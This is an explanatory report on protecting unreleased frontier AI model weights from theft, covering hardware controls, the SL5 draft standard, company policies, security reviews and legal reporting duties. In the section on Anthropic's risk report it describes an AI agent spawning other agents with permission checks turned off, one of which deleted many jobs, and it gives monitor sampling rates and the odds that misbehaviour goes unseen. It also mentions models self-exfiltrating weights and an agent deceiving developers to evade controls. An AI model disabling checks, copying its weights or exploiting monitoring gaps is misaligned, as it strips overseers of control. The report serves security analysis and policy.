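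Current chips don't fully meet this description. The draft notes that memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depends on the server's main processor, so someone who compromises that processor might defeat it. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise. An attacker might also get data out by combining several approved operations that are each harmless alone. To prevent this, the chip could enforce a fixed order of operations, or the lab could allow only a few larger programs that it has checked as a whole. The first option depends on the chip's maker, and the second makes the lab's software harder to write and change.

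Confidential computing doesn't limit what the model sends out, so the lab still needs an egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave. A separate device or a physically slow connection can enforce this limit in hardware, holding transfers to a fixed maximum rate regardless of the servers' commands. The limit works even if nobody notices the attack. But it also slows urgent legitimate transfers, so the lab has to plan another route for large files.

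Isolated storage has no network connection to the outside, so an intruder would need physical access or help from an insider. It suits old checkpoints and helpful-only models that the lab rarely uses. A checkpoint in active training has to be kept near the thousands of chips that train it, so the lab has to isolate the whole cluster instead.

### The SL5 draft standard

The most detailed public plan for going further is the SL5 Task Force's draft standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published as version 0.1 in March 2026. It has 43 controls in 10 families, such as access control, physical protection and supply-chain risk. Nearly all come from NIST SP 800-53, the American government's main catalogue of security controls, with added guidance for AI. The draft covers only the measures that take longest to prepare, and later versions will add more ordinary ones. Its named contributors include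 OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

The plan puts development, training and internal use of the protected models on a network with no outside connections. The weights, and everything that needs direct access to them, are kept in "Weight Enclaves", which are more strictly isolated systems inside that network. Each enclave occupies a single site, and hardware caps its output. It runs only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody can write and run programs interactively inside it.

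Researchers would do most of their work on the wider isolated network. AI agents could write and run experiments there on confined machines with few permissions, without waiting for people to review all the code. Everyday research would stay fairly quick, but interpretability researchers and others who need the weights themselves would have to wait for approval each time they changed a program.

The isolated network also has to take in outside data, including text that could contain hidden instructions for a model. The draft requires the lab to hold all such data in a separate area and screen it first, but says that no current screening method reliably stops a sophisticated attacker. The output cap is therefore an important backup, because it still applies if hidden instructions cause a model to help with a theft.

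The draft doesn't say how low the cap should be. It assumes the model is much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary, and calls for other controls if it isn't. That assumption is weakest for a lab close to fully automating AI research, which is the situation the group mainly designed the plan for. Such a lab would run huge numbers of agents, and at 100 billion tokens a day their outputs would match the size of a 2 TB model within a week. The plan therefore only works if the lab can keep most of that output inside the enclave.

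### What a lab has to order years ahead

The group wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. Most of the software and procedures could wait for that decision, but some other parts would have to come earlier.

| What the lab needs | Why it has to start early |
|---|---|
| Accelerators with their own memory protection, encrypted links and tamper resistance | Designers have to include these features before the chip goes into production, and nobody can add them afterwards |
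| Secure buildings | Walls, floors and ceilings have to form a complete enclosure, with shielding against stray signals built in |
| Shielded racks for machines that hold weights | They have to reduce signals across a wide range of frequencies by 100 decibels, to a ten-billionth of their power |
| Thoroughly vetted staff | Building a vetting programme takes time, and only staff cleared at the highest level may enter the secure areas without an escort |
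| Trustworthy suppliers | The lab has to assess suppliers, inspect components and, where it can, find more than one source |

Chips are probably the hardest item, because a lab has to tell manufacturers what it needs while they are still designing them, and it can't make up for a late start by spending more. If the chips a lab installs in 2028 lack the needed features, the lab will have to wait for another generation or accept weaker protection. The draft lists the availability of suitable chips as an open question.

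Money can speed up construction, but adding a complete shielded enclosure to a finished, ordinary data centre may still be very difficult. A lab planning new sites now could therefore include the enclosure in at least one of them, even if it hasn't decided whether it will need SL5. If it never did, it would have spent money on an unneeded enclosure, but much less than it would cost to replace a finished building.

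Even if the protection arrives on schedule, it may come too late for the first models that need it. According to the draft, OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page about the project, the SL5 Task Force predicts that on the current path AI will probably automate AI research before labs reach SL5. Until then, a lab would have to rely on low egress limits, fewer copies and whatever confidential computing its existing chips support.

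### Training spread over several sites

The draft's rules conflict with training one model at several sites. They bar enclaves at different sites from connecting directly over a network, and they require any transfer above the output cap to travel on encrypted physical media, such as a box of drives under guard. Labs may want several sites because a single one can't always get enough electricity or chips.

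The conflict is hard to avoid because after each training step, the sites have to combine their gradients, the numbers that show how each weight should change. There is one gradient for every weight, so a full set is about as large as the model. A cap low enough to stop someone from sending out the weights will also stop the sites from exchanging gradients.

Suppose two sites train a trillion-weight model, store each gradient in two bytes and combine their results every 20 seconds. Each site has to send 2 TB every 20 seconds, which takes a connection of 800 gigabits a second. That is 800,000 times a cap of 1 megabit a second. Over a 90-day run, the sites would combine their results 388,800 times, compared with only 90 times if they relied on a daily delivery of drives.

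Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that reinforcement learning might work with one exchange a day between sites. This is more plausible than for ordinary pretraining because much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts at problems, and each site could do that for some time with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Nobody has shown that a frontier lab could train this way without losing much of the benefit of the second site.

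The alternative is to allow a fast encrypted link between enclaves. The draft requires links elsewhere on the isolated network to have two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. It leaves open whether even several such devices could protect a long-distance link from a leading state. Government agencies and their contractors can use devices certified to a higher standard, which might help if labs could get them too. But encryption protects data only in transit. An intruder who controlled a machine at one end could use the link to move weights at full speed, so the second site would need protection as strong as the first.

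A lab could also pretrain across several sites under weaker protection, then move the model into a single enclave for post-training. This would protect the versions that are easiest to misuse, including the helpful-only model, but leave the pretraining checkpoints more exposed. The attackers best able to finish training those checkpoints are the states that SL5 is meant to stop. For a model that needs SL5 from the start, the safest choice under the current draft is to do all the training at one site, even if that means a smaller model or a longer run.

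## Judging whether a lab's protection is good enough

Outsiders can't inspect most of a lab's defences, so they have to judge them from company policies, press reports of reviews, and incidents that became public. All of these can reveal less than they seem to. For example, a policy may cover only released models, and a review may rely on documents the lab wrote itself. By December 2026 there was good evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic could not reliably keep their weights from a determined state. There was much less evidence about how well any lab protected its unfinished models from everyone else.

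### Questions to ask

| Question | A reassuring answer | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which versions does the protection cover? | Every copy of the weights, including checkpoints, test variants and helpful-only models | "Our deployed models" |
| From what point in training? | The first checkpoint | Once a test finds a dangerous ability, or at release |
| Against which attackers? | Named classes of attacker, with the exclusions stated | "Industry-leading security" |
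| Who tested it? | Outsiders who tried to reach the weights | Only the team that built it |
| With what access? | Internal systems, logs and staff, with freedom to publish | Public documents, or a report the lab wrote |

Whether a lab's protection is good enough depends partly on when it starts, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a lab spends three months on pretraining and one on post-training, then tests the model for dangerous abilities and releases it three months later. The model goes without stronger protection for four of the seven months before release if that protection begins with the test, and for all seven if it begins at release. Protection that starts late also does nothing about copies someone has already taken.

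Rules that depend on tests are becoming less reliable because the tests are becoming less informative. Transformer's *Going in blind* reports that Anthropic could no longer use its existing benchmarks to track Claude Opus 4.6's progress in hacking, and that the model had roughly reached the score limits used to rule out the next level of ability in AI research. Anthropic then surveyed 16 employees, who decided that the model probably wasn't capable enough to cross that threshold. The company also warned that getting a clear result on biological and similar weapons might soon be "difficult or impossible". A lab can avoid much of this problem by applying strong protection to every large training run from the start, whatever the tests show.

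The protected area also has to include machines that other organisations run. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during three security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces this to a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment. The incidents show that a lab's controls may not apply where its partners run its models, although no weights were stolen.

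### What five companies have promised

Most developers with a published safety policy promise to secure their weights. The August 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 11 policies that cover weight security and nine that set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which stricter rules apply. The security promises differ considerably in when they take effect and whom they are meant to stop. The table uses Anthropic's 2026 policy and the 2025 frameworks of the other four companies. Companies revise these documents often, so newer versions may have different terms.

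| Company and document | What it promises | When the stronger protection starts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy version 3 (2026) | Security against criminal groups, hacktivists, corporate espionage and some insiders | It already applies to the company's models generally |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Security controls such as restricted access and independent audits | Before deployment for a "High" ability; during development for a "Critical" one |
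| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Recommended levels from about SL2, for serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, to about SL4, for fully automating AI research | When a model reaches the relevant level of ability |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Restricted access and protection against hacking, limited for the most dangerous models to what is feasible and commercially practical | When Meta judges the model's risk to be high or critical |
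| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Security sufficient to stop a motivated attacker without state backing | At once, without waiting for a test |

OpenAI's framework explicitly covers models in development only for the highest category of ability. Under the rule for "High" abilities, a model could spend months on research machines before its safeguards were due. Google DeepMind's recommendations are the easiest to compare with RAND's scale, but a pretraining checkpoint may be hard to place on that scale because testers can't yet draw out its abilities. xAI's promise has no such delay, but it doesn't cover state attackers. Meta's wording lets the company weigh the cost of protection against its business interests, even for a model it considers too dangerous to keep developing.

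Anthropic's rule is the simplest to apply to an early version. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's ASL-3 measures continue to cover all its models. The policy also requires protection against insiders. Its recommendations for the whole industry extend this to protection against the chief executive and name RAND's SL4, but SL4 is not a commitment by Anthropic. Whether the rule covers a half-trained checkpoint depends on whether Anthropic counts it as a "model".

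In early December 2026, Anthropic added a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), which also reports that the company has postponed its next frontier pretraining run until at least January 2027. The wait gives security staff time to check permissions before many employees and agents start using the model, but it comes too late to protect checkpoints saved during training.

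The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, grades what companies publish. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic's safety framework a B−, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C− and xAI's a D. It also found that even the leading companies were retreating from earlier commitments. Because the grades cover whole frameworks, of which weight security is only one part, and did not require an attempted break-in, they are better evidence of how seriously a company plans than of how hard its weights are to steal.

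A framework can also contain everything a regulator asks for and still be inadequate. METR based its template for developers, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. METR warns in the document that it doesn't believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

### What Anthropic's risk report leaves out of scope

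Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is the most detailed account a lab has published of its own limits. It was issued on 14 August, covers February to July 2026, and follows a first report in February. It has a section on unreleased models, describes a review that takes place before internal use, and discusses weight security in an appendix.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a close reading by the blogger Faisal, summarises that appendix. ASL-3 protection is meant to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage. It is not meant to stop sophisticated insiders and states that chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently stop those attackers. According to Faisal, Anthropic also said that its security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 was not good enough and that it was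 investing heavily to improve it.

ASL-3 and SL3 sound alike but come from different scales, and these exclusions affect how they compare. RAND's SL3 should probably stop an insider who starts with significant access. If Anthropic's rules exclude the more sophisticated insiders, a lab could fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3. The new requirement to protect against insiders narrows this gap but doesn't close it while that exclusion remains.

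In the blog post, Anthropic gives three reasons why it expects the problem to get harder. New computing capacity keeps arriving from providers whose security is uneven. Better models strengthen attackers faster than defences mature. And as the company makes distillation and anonymous use harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. The third reason applies especially to a model that outsiders can't use at all.

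The appendix lists ten controls. Four limit what a stolen login can do: hardware security keys, checks on which device is connecting, hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts, and a block on sensitive operations from unapproved locations. Another four restrict software and data. Only approved programs may run, the network is split into segments, cloud storage is confined to set locations, and limits on outgoing data slow any removal of weights. Two people must also approve access to the weights, and a central system monitors for unusual activity.

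Anthropic removed caveats about six of the ten controls from the public version and didn't say which six. If every combination of six were equally likely, the chance that at least one of the two most relevant controls, the egress limits and the two-person rule, had a caveat would be 87 per cent. The caveats may be minor, and publishing them could help a thief, but without them an outsider can't assume that all ten controls work.

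Some incidents in the report are more informative than the list. In one, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted many jobs. Anthropic learned of the agents from the deletions, because its monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor the agents. The company thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but no record exists that could confirm this. An agent that had copied a file instead would have been harder to notice. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the bypass, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all staff and all use on such clusters.

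The report also gives rates for that monitoring. One program examines a quarter of the most consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2 per cent of most other internal traffic in which models use tools. At 0.2 per cent, if the choice is random, an agent that misbehaves in 100 separate exchanges has an 18 per cent chance that the program looks at any of them:

1 − (1 − 0.002)^100 = 0.18

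For 1,000 exchanges the chance is 86 per cent. Sampling can therefore reveal a long campaign, but a lab can't rely on it to catch a short theft, so it also needs controls that block copying.

#### Whether cloud providers count as insiders

Much of the hardware that holds Claude's weights belongs to Amazon and Google. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that corporate espionage teams at those companies could extract the weights without much difficulty, though at great risk to their business. Anthropic's ASL-3 commitments include protection against corporate espionage, so the post concludes that Anthropic is probably breaking its own policy. It adds that security measures Anthropic had recommended to others were not yet standard practice in data centres.

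The dispute is about which attackers are excluded. The 2025 wording quoted in the post excludes state programmes and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the ability to develop attacks from unknown flaws. The post argues that cloud companies probably do not fit this description, because their staff would not need to exploit an unknown flaw and because more than ten organisations have comparable skill. The opposing view is that a provider's employees with access to the machines are sophisticated insiders, so they are excluded too.

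The post argues from wording and plausible access, and reports no attempt to extract anything. Its practical point holds on either reading. If a provider's employees are excluded as insiders, the policy offers no assurance against several of the people closest to the weights. A policy would be clearer if it said which employees of cloud providers it is meant to stop.

### The reviews reported in December 2026

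On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Faisal gives the fullest second-hand account of the findings. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the companies' security, told the newspaper they were "not even fully" at that level. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between the risks the labs describe and what they spend on cybersecurity.

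Anthropic objected that RAND did the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a serious limitation because RAND's levels describe whether an attack would succeed, which is difficult to judge without seeing where the weights are and who can reach them. An outside reviewer can miss gaps as well as controls that the company keeps secret. Reuters could not verify the report independently, and the two people who gave the ratings are anonymous.

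The objection affects only part of the finding. Whether Anthropic is at SL3 or slightly below depends on internal details, but the conclusion that it can't reliably stop a capable state matches its own August report. OpenAI has made no equally explicit public admission, so the conclusion about OpenAI relies more on the reviewers and on what its incidents have revealed.

Retellings have already made the rating sound more definite. The introduction to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) places both companies "below the required" third level, but the article itself says at or below it, and RAND's levels are not requirements. The accounts also give each company a single rating, without distinguishing the public service from the research clusters where early versions are kept. Protection could differ greatly between the two.

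Access to a lab's internal documents can make a reviewer's verdict harsher as well as more favorable. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had the internal version of the August report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from that document, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it redacted nothing. The review covered the risk from misaligned models, so a lab couldn't cite it as a test of its weight security.

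According to the blog post on the August report, a member of METR's staff had more direct access and spent three weeks in February and March trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring. The tester found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. This is much stronger evidence than a reading of policies, but the test covered only one defence and predated the company's latest models.

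CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, used Claude to help them break into OpenAI in September. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) describes the attack as part of security testing and reports that it reached private code.

Three people with a commercial AI model are a smaller team than the ten professionals in RAND's description of a criminal syndicate, so their success suggests that at least one part of OpenAI's network was below SL3 at the time. Their success doesn't show that they could have taken a frontier model, because weights may be behind further barriers and are much larger than code. But private code can reveal how those barriers work, and a state would have more time and people to look for a way past them.

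Stealing an unreleased model seemed to become more valuable the week the reviews appeared. According to Faisal, the NSA warned on 2 December that recent undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies were a "significant threat" to the systems that encrypt the world's data. If unreleased models helped make those discoveries, a thief could try to reproduce them with a stolen copy.

### The AI 2027 scenario and its security forecast

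In April 2025 a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published AI 2027, a month-by-month story about how AI might develop. The leading American AI company in the story is the fictional OpenBrain. In January 2027 OpenBrain has a model called Agent-2, which never finishes training because the company updates the model's weights daily with new data. OpenBrain uses Agent-2 to speed up its research and decides not to release it.

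In February, China steals the weights. Spies inside the company help the thieves get in, and the thieves use an employee's administrator credentials to copy a different piece of the model from each of many servers. An AI system that monitors network traffic notices the unusual transfer, and the company tells the White House, but the weights are already gone. The American government then puts its own people on the company's security team and attacks Chinese AI projects in return. China has the model but fewer chips to run it on.

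If the servers' combined outbound traffic had been limited to 100 megabits a second, copying out a 2.5-terabyte model would have taken about 56 hours, so the alert in the story would have come in time. Requiring a second person's approval for administrator access would also have made one employee's credentials much less useful.

In a security forecast written to support the scenario, Dean expected leading American labs to reach SL3 in 2026 and estimated that about 1,000 staff had access. The table compares the forecast and the scenario with events up to early December 2026.

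| Expectation from April 2025 | What is known so far |
|---|---|
| Leading labs reach SL3 during 2026 | Reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below it in December |
| About 1,000 staff have access | RAND's SL3 benchmark would let at most 170 work directly with weights; how many do at each lab is not public |
| A company keeps its best model for its own research | Anthropic uses the unreleased Model 2 heavily; many staff at both labs doubt their best models can be released |
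| A state steals a model still in training, in February 2027 | No public evidence of such a theft, and the date has not arrived |
| AI monitoring detects the theft quickly | In July 2026 OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff took over five hours to begin stopping the agents |

The expectation about SL3 was slightly optimistic. The figure of 1,000 people with access is ambiguous, because access can mean permission to read the weights or only permission to send the model questions. Most staff only need to send questions. Giving a thousand people access through a well-designed internal service would be compatible with SL3, as long as they couldn't all copy the files.

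Events have also differed from the story in ways that affect its lesson. The story presents human spies as the main inside threat, and real labs are hiring counterintelligence staff to deal with them. But the largest known break-in at a lab's research systems in 2026 was by the lab's own AI agents. Chinese developers have also gained a great deal through distillation, which doesn't require spies.

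Critics of the scenario think it moves too fast, and part of the case for urgent security depends on that pace. As Banerjee argues, stolen weights are worth far more to a state if they greatly speed up research than if public models are about to catch up. Supporters can reply that a lab did keep a strong model internal, and did so earlier than the scenario predicted. A reader who rejects the scenario's dates still has reason to take seriously its order of events, in which the lab delays release, the gap between its private and public models grows, and theft becomes the only quick way to close that gap.

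A correct forecast of SL3 is also worrying, because both the forecasters and RAND consider SL3 too weak to stop a leading state. The labs' security has therefore roughly matched a scenario in which the theft succeeds.

### Whether labs should aim for SL5

Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, argues that the United States should sprint towards SL5 with a national programme. The case for this is that if a model could automate AI research or help break widely used encryption, the most capable states would make stealing it a top priority, and only SL5 is meant to stop that kind of operation.

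Nevo and others who think the goal is reachable say labs still need government help to get there. A company can't gather secret intelligence on who is targeting it or vet staff as a security agency can. Mehta reports that Rosen wants the labs to have access to classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. Many of the necessary measures, such as isolated networks and shielded rooms, are already familiar in government, but applying them to tens of thousands of chips in constant use is new.

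The main reason for doubt is that the weights are in constant use. A state can lock a weapon design in a safe and take it out a few times a year, but the weights of a working model have to be in the memory of many chips all day, while engineers maintain the machines and agents send them requests. Government secrets also leak, as the cases of Hanssen and Montes showed. Some of RAND's experts doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

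Daily use exposes the model less than this suggests if users receive only its answers and a hard cap limits outgoing data. But these measures do little to stop a technician from carrying out a drive or a supplier from tampering with a chip before delivery. The sceptics are therefore more convincing about insiders and supply chains than about theft over a network.

It also matters what success would mean. SL5 is meant to stop most top-priority operations, not all of them, so even a lab that reached it might eventually lose a model. But a lab only needs to keep an early version safe until others have something similar. Suppose that state attackers have a fixed chance each month of stealing a model, and that a theft would matter for 14 months:

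| Chance of theft each month | Chance of theft within 14 months | Chance of theft within 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77% | 52% |
| 5% | 51% | 30% |
| 1% | 13% | 7% |

Protection that sometimes fails can still be worth paying for. In the table, cutting the monthly chance of theft from 10 to 5 per cent prevents about a third of the thefts that would otherwise happen over 14 months. The monthly figures are invented, and real attackers would learn from failure. Shortening the time that a model stays far ahead of public ones also helps, though a lab that is holding a model back for safety can't simply release it.

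The other objection is that better security could slow development. Mehta reports that Rosen thinks it would require labs to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their supply chains and restrict what employees can access. If only one lab accepts the delay, it may fall behind a less careful rival, whose model would then be the one most worth stealing.

That is more an argument for a common rule than against security. Neuberger thinks the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". OpenAI itself, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, asks governments to require frontier developers, and the companies that host and use their models, to secure the systems they control. A general duty to secure systems could mean anything from SL2 to SL5, so most of the cost would depend on the level a government chose.

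Government help also has a drawback, because officials who vet a lab's staff and watch its networks gain influence over the lab, and possibly access to its models. A national programme would need to limit what agencies could do with the access it gave them.

The two sides disagree less about the next step. Even people who think SL5 is impossible have reason to want labs to reach SL3 fully, because criminals and ordinary insiders could do serious harm with a stolen model. Labs could then reserve the most burdensome measures for a few systems, such as those that hold helpful-only models and the strongest unreleased models. They would still have to make decisions about chips and buildings early.

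### Data-centre standards and the work at NIST

A lab or cloud provider may cite its certificates when asked about security. The common ones are useful but don't fully cover the protection of model weights.

| Standard | What an assessor examines | What it leaves open for model weights |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Whether a company's controls meet general criteria for security and related aims, often over several months | The company describes the system under review, which may not include its research clusters |
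| ISO/IEC 27001 | Whether an organisation manages its security risks systematically | The organisation sets the scope and decides which risks to accept |
| FedRAMP High | Whether a cloud service meets a demanding set of federal controls | It covers the provider's service, not how a lab uses it to store and copy checkpoints |

None of these standards limits how much data can leave a site based on the size of the model, or requires labs to prevent authorised researchers from reading its weights. They also don't measure whether a site could withstand an attack by a state that had made the model a priority. A certified data centre can therefore hold a checkpoint that any of several hundred people could copy. When a lab cites a certificate, the scope statement is worth reading first because it shows whether the assessor looked at the machines used for training.

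The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is adapting its general guidance to AI. In August 2025 it proposed overlays for SP 800-53, its main catalogue of security controls. An overlay selects the controls that matter for a particular use and explains how to apply them. NIST planned five, including one for organisations that develop AI systems. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its widely used Cybersecurity Framework to protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. In January 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also asked for evidence on securing AI agents.

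This work is voluntary and is meant for a wide range of organisations, most of which will never hold a frontier model. It can make ordinary controls more consistent and give auditors a common vocabulary, but it does not by itself explain how a lab can keep a trillion-weight checkpoint from an intelligence service. The SL5 Task Force attempts that in its draft, which takes nearly all its controls from the same catalogue, so NIST could adopt parts of it without starting again. An assessor would then have specific things to check, such as the maximum rate at which data can leave a training cluster and how many people can change that limit.

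## Legal duties and the response to a loss

A lab that discovers the theft of an unreleased model may have to tell the European Union's AI Office within five days. California, New York and Illinois in most cases require a report only if the theft has injured someone. None of these laws sets a security level like RAND's SL3, so how well a lab must protect its early versions depends largely on what it has promised.

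### What the state and European laws require

| Law | Who it covers | When the duty to protect weights starts | Deadline for reporting a loss | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers using more than 10^26 operations to train a model; the security duty is for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | During training, though the exact point is unclear | 15 days, normally only if someone has died or been injured | $1 million per violation |
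| New York RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same | 72 hours, on the same condition | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315, in force from 1 January 2027 | The same thresholds | The same, but only from 2028 | 72 hours, on the same condition | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
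| EU AI Act, Article 55, with its Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations | The start of the main pretraining run, on the Commission's reading | Five days under the Code, with no injury needed | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

*California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Developers must follow their own frameworks and can be penalized if they don't. This gives published promises some legal force, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep those promises small. The RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same words about weights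 but requires developers to describe their measures "in detail".

These laws may not protect the earliest checkpoints. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations, but the model becomes a "frontier model" only once its training has used more than that. A trillion-weight model trained on 20 tokens per weight would have used only 6 × 10^25 operations by the halfway point, so on a strict reading the rules on frontier models would not yet apply to it. A court might read the reference to unreleased weights more broadly.

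#### Why most thefts need no report in the United States

All three states define a reportable "critical safety incident" in nearly the same way. Unauthorised access to model weights, or their removal, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied a lab's best unreleased model, these laws would not require the lab to tell anyone unless someone was killed or injured as a result.

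There are two main exceptions. A lab must report harm from a catastrophic risk, which can include more than $1 billion in property damage even if no one is injured. It must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The second exception could cover an agent that lied to staff while copying its own weights, but not a human thief.

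The states also require a lab to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This duty is of limited help after a theft, because it applies only if the theft qualifies as a critical safety incident.

New York nearly adopted a broader rule. An earlier text of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, counted the theft, accidental release or escape of model weights as a safety incident if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, reports that the governor negotiated changes with legislators that brought key definitions closer to California's, and signed the final version in March 2026.

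Under a narrow reporting rule, officials who learn of a theft only after an injury have missed the time when a warning would help most. The rule does spare them many reports of minor intrusions, and it keeps details of successful attacks out of another government database, though New York already exempts these reports from its public records law. The new state office that will implement the act can consider additional reporting requirements, so it might restore some of what legislators removed.

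#### Illinois and its audits

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds an annual independent audit, starting in 2028. The auditor will see the unredacted documents and check whether a large developer has followed its framework, including the part on unreleased weights. The act doesn't require the auditor to attempt a break-in, so an audit could confirm that a lab followed its framework without showing that the framework's protections are adequate.

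The Illinois act sets a January 2028 start date for the framework and the audit, but gives no later date for incident reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) nevertheless lists incident reporting among the duties that begin in January 2028. A lab would be safer treating the 72-hour reporting deadline as binding from January 2027. The penalties in the table come from an earlier version of the bill, also published by the Illinois General Assembly.

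#### The European duties

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies to provide adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models and their physical infrastructure, and to report serious incidents without undue delay. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the article applies to companies that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out the details, and companies that don't sign it must meet Article 55 by other means.

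The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits signatories to protect a model throughout its life, until they publish the weights or securely delete them. Signatories must name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* describes some of the measures for unreleased models: a register of every device and location that holds the weights, controls against copying them to unmanaged devices, and regular inspections of sensitive sites. These measures are much more specific than anything in the American state laws.

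A model's lifecycle begins at the start of its large pretraining run, according to Commission guidelines that METR quotes in its template framework. But the Code exempts a model that is less capable than one anyone can download, and lets signatories strengthen protection in stages as abilities grow. A lab could argue that a checkpoint from the first weeks needs little protection because public models are still better, even though a state or large company with enough computers could finish the training.

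It is also uncertain whether Article 55 covers a model that is never placed on the market, because the Act excludes research, testing and development before that point. The Commission's interpretation of a model's lifecycle fits a release candidate intended for European customers fairly well. It fits a model kept for internal research much less well, even though such a model may be the most valuable one to steal.

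The Code's five-day deadline applies when a model's involvement led to a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights". This wording fits a model that copies itself better than a person who steals the weights, but the brackets around "self-" suggest that the drafters meant both. After the first report, the lab must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

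The penalties differ even more than the deadlines. For a company with worldwide turnover of $50 billion, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

### The American federal position

Congress has set no general security standard for unreleased weights. Federal law punishes the thief, as Linwei Ding's conviction showed, but leaves most decisions about protection to the lab.

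In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

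Both measures mainly affect who can use a model and when. They don't make the stored files harder to steal, and they may lengthen the period in which theft is the only way to get the model. If the government delays a release by two months, the lab has to guard the unreleased model for two more months.

A January 2025 rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for some allied countries. A lab could have needed the government's permission to keep a checkpoint in a foreign data centre. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The action against Anthropic shows that the department can still use its export powers against particular models.

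### Whether early access adds a risk

Officials and testers who see a model before release may find dangers the lab missed, and an intelligence agency may know who is trying to steal it. But involving them exposes the model to more people, accounts and machines.

The added risk from sharing a model with outside organisations depends mostly on whether they receive the weights. Suppose a lab has a 5 per cent chance of losing a model during the month before release, and it sends copies to three organisations that each have a 2 per cent chance of losing theirs. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.95 × 0.98³, or about 11 per cent. In this invented example, three fairly careful partners roughly double the risk. If the partners only send questions to a model on the lab's servers, a thief with a stolen login can get the model's answers but not its weights.

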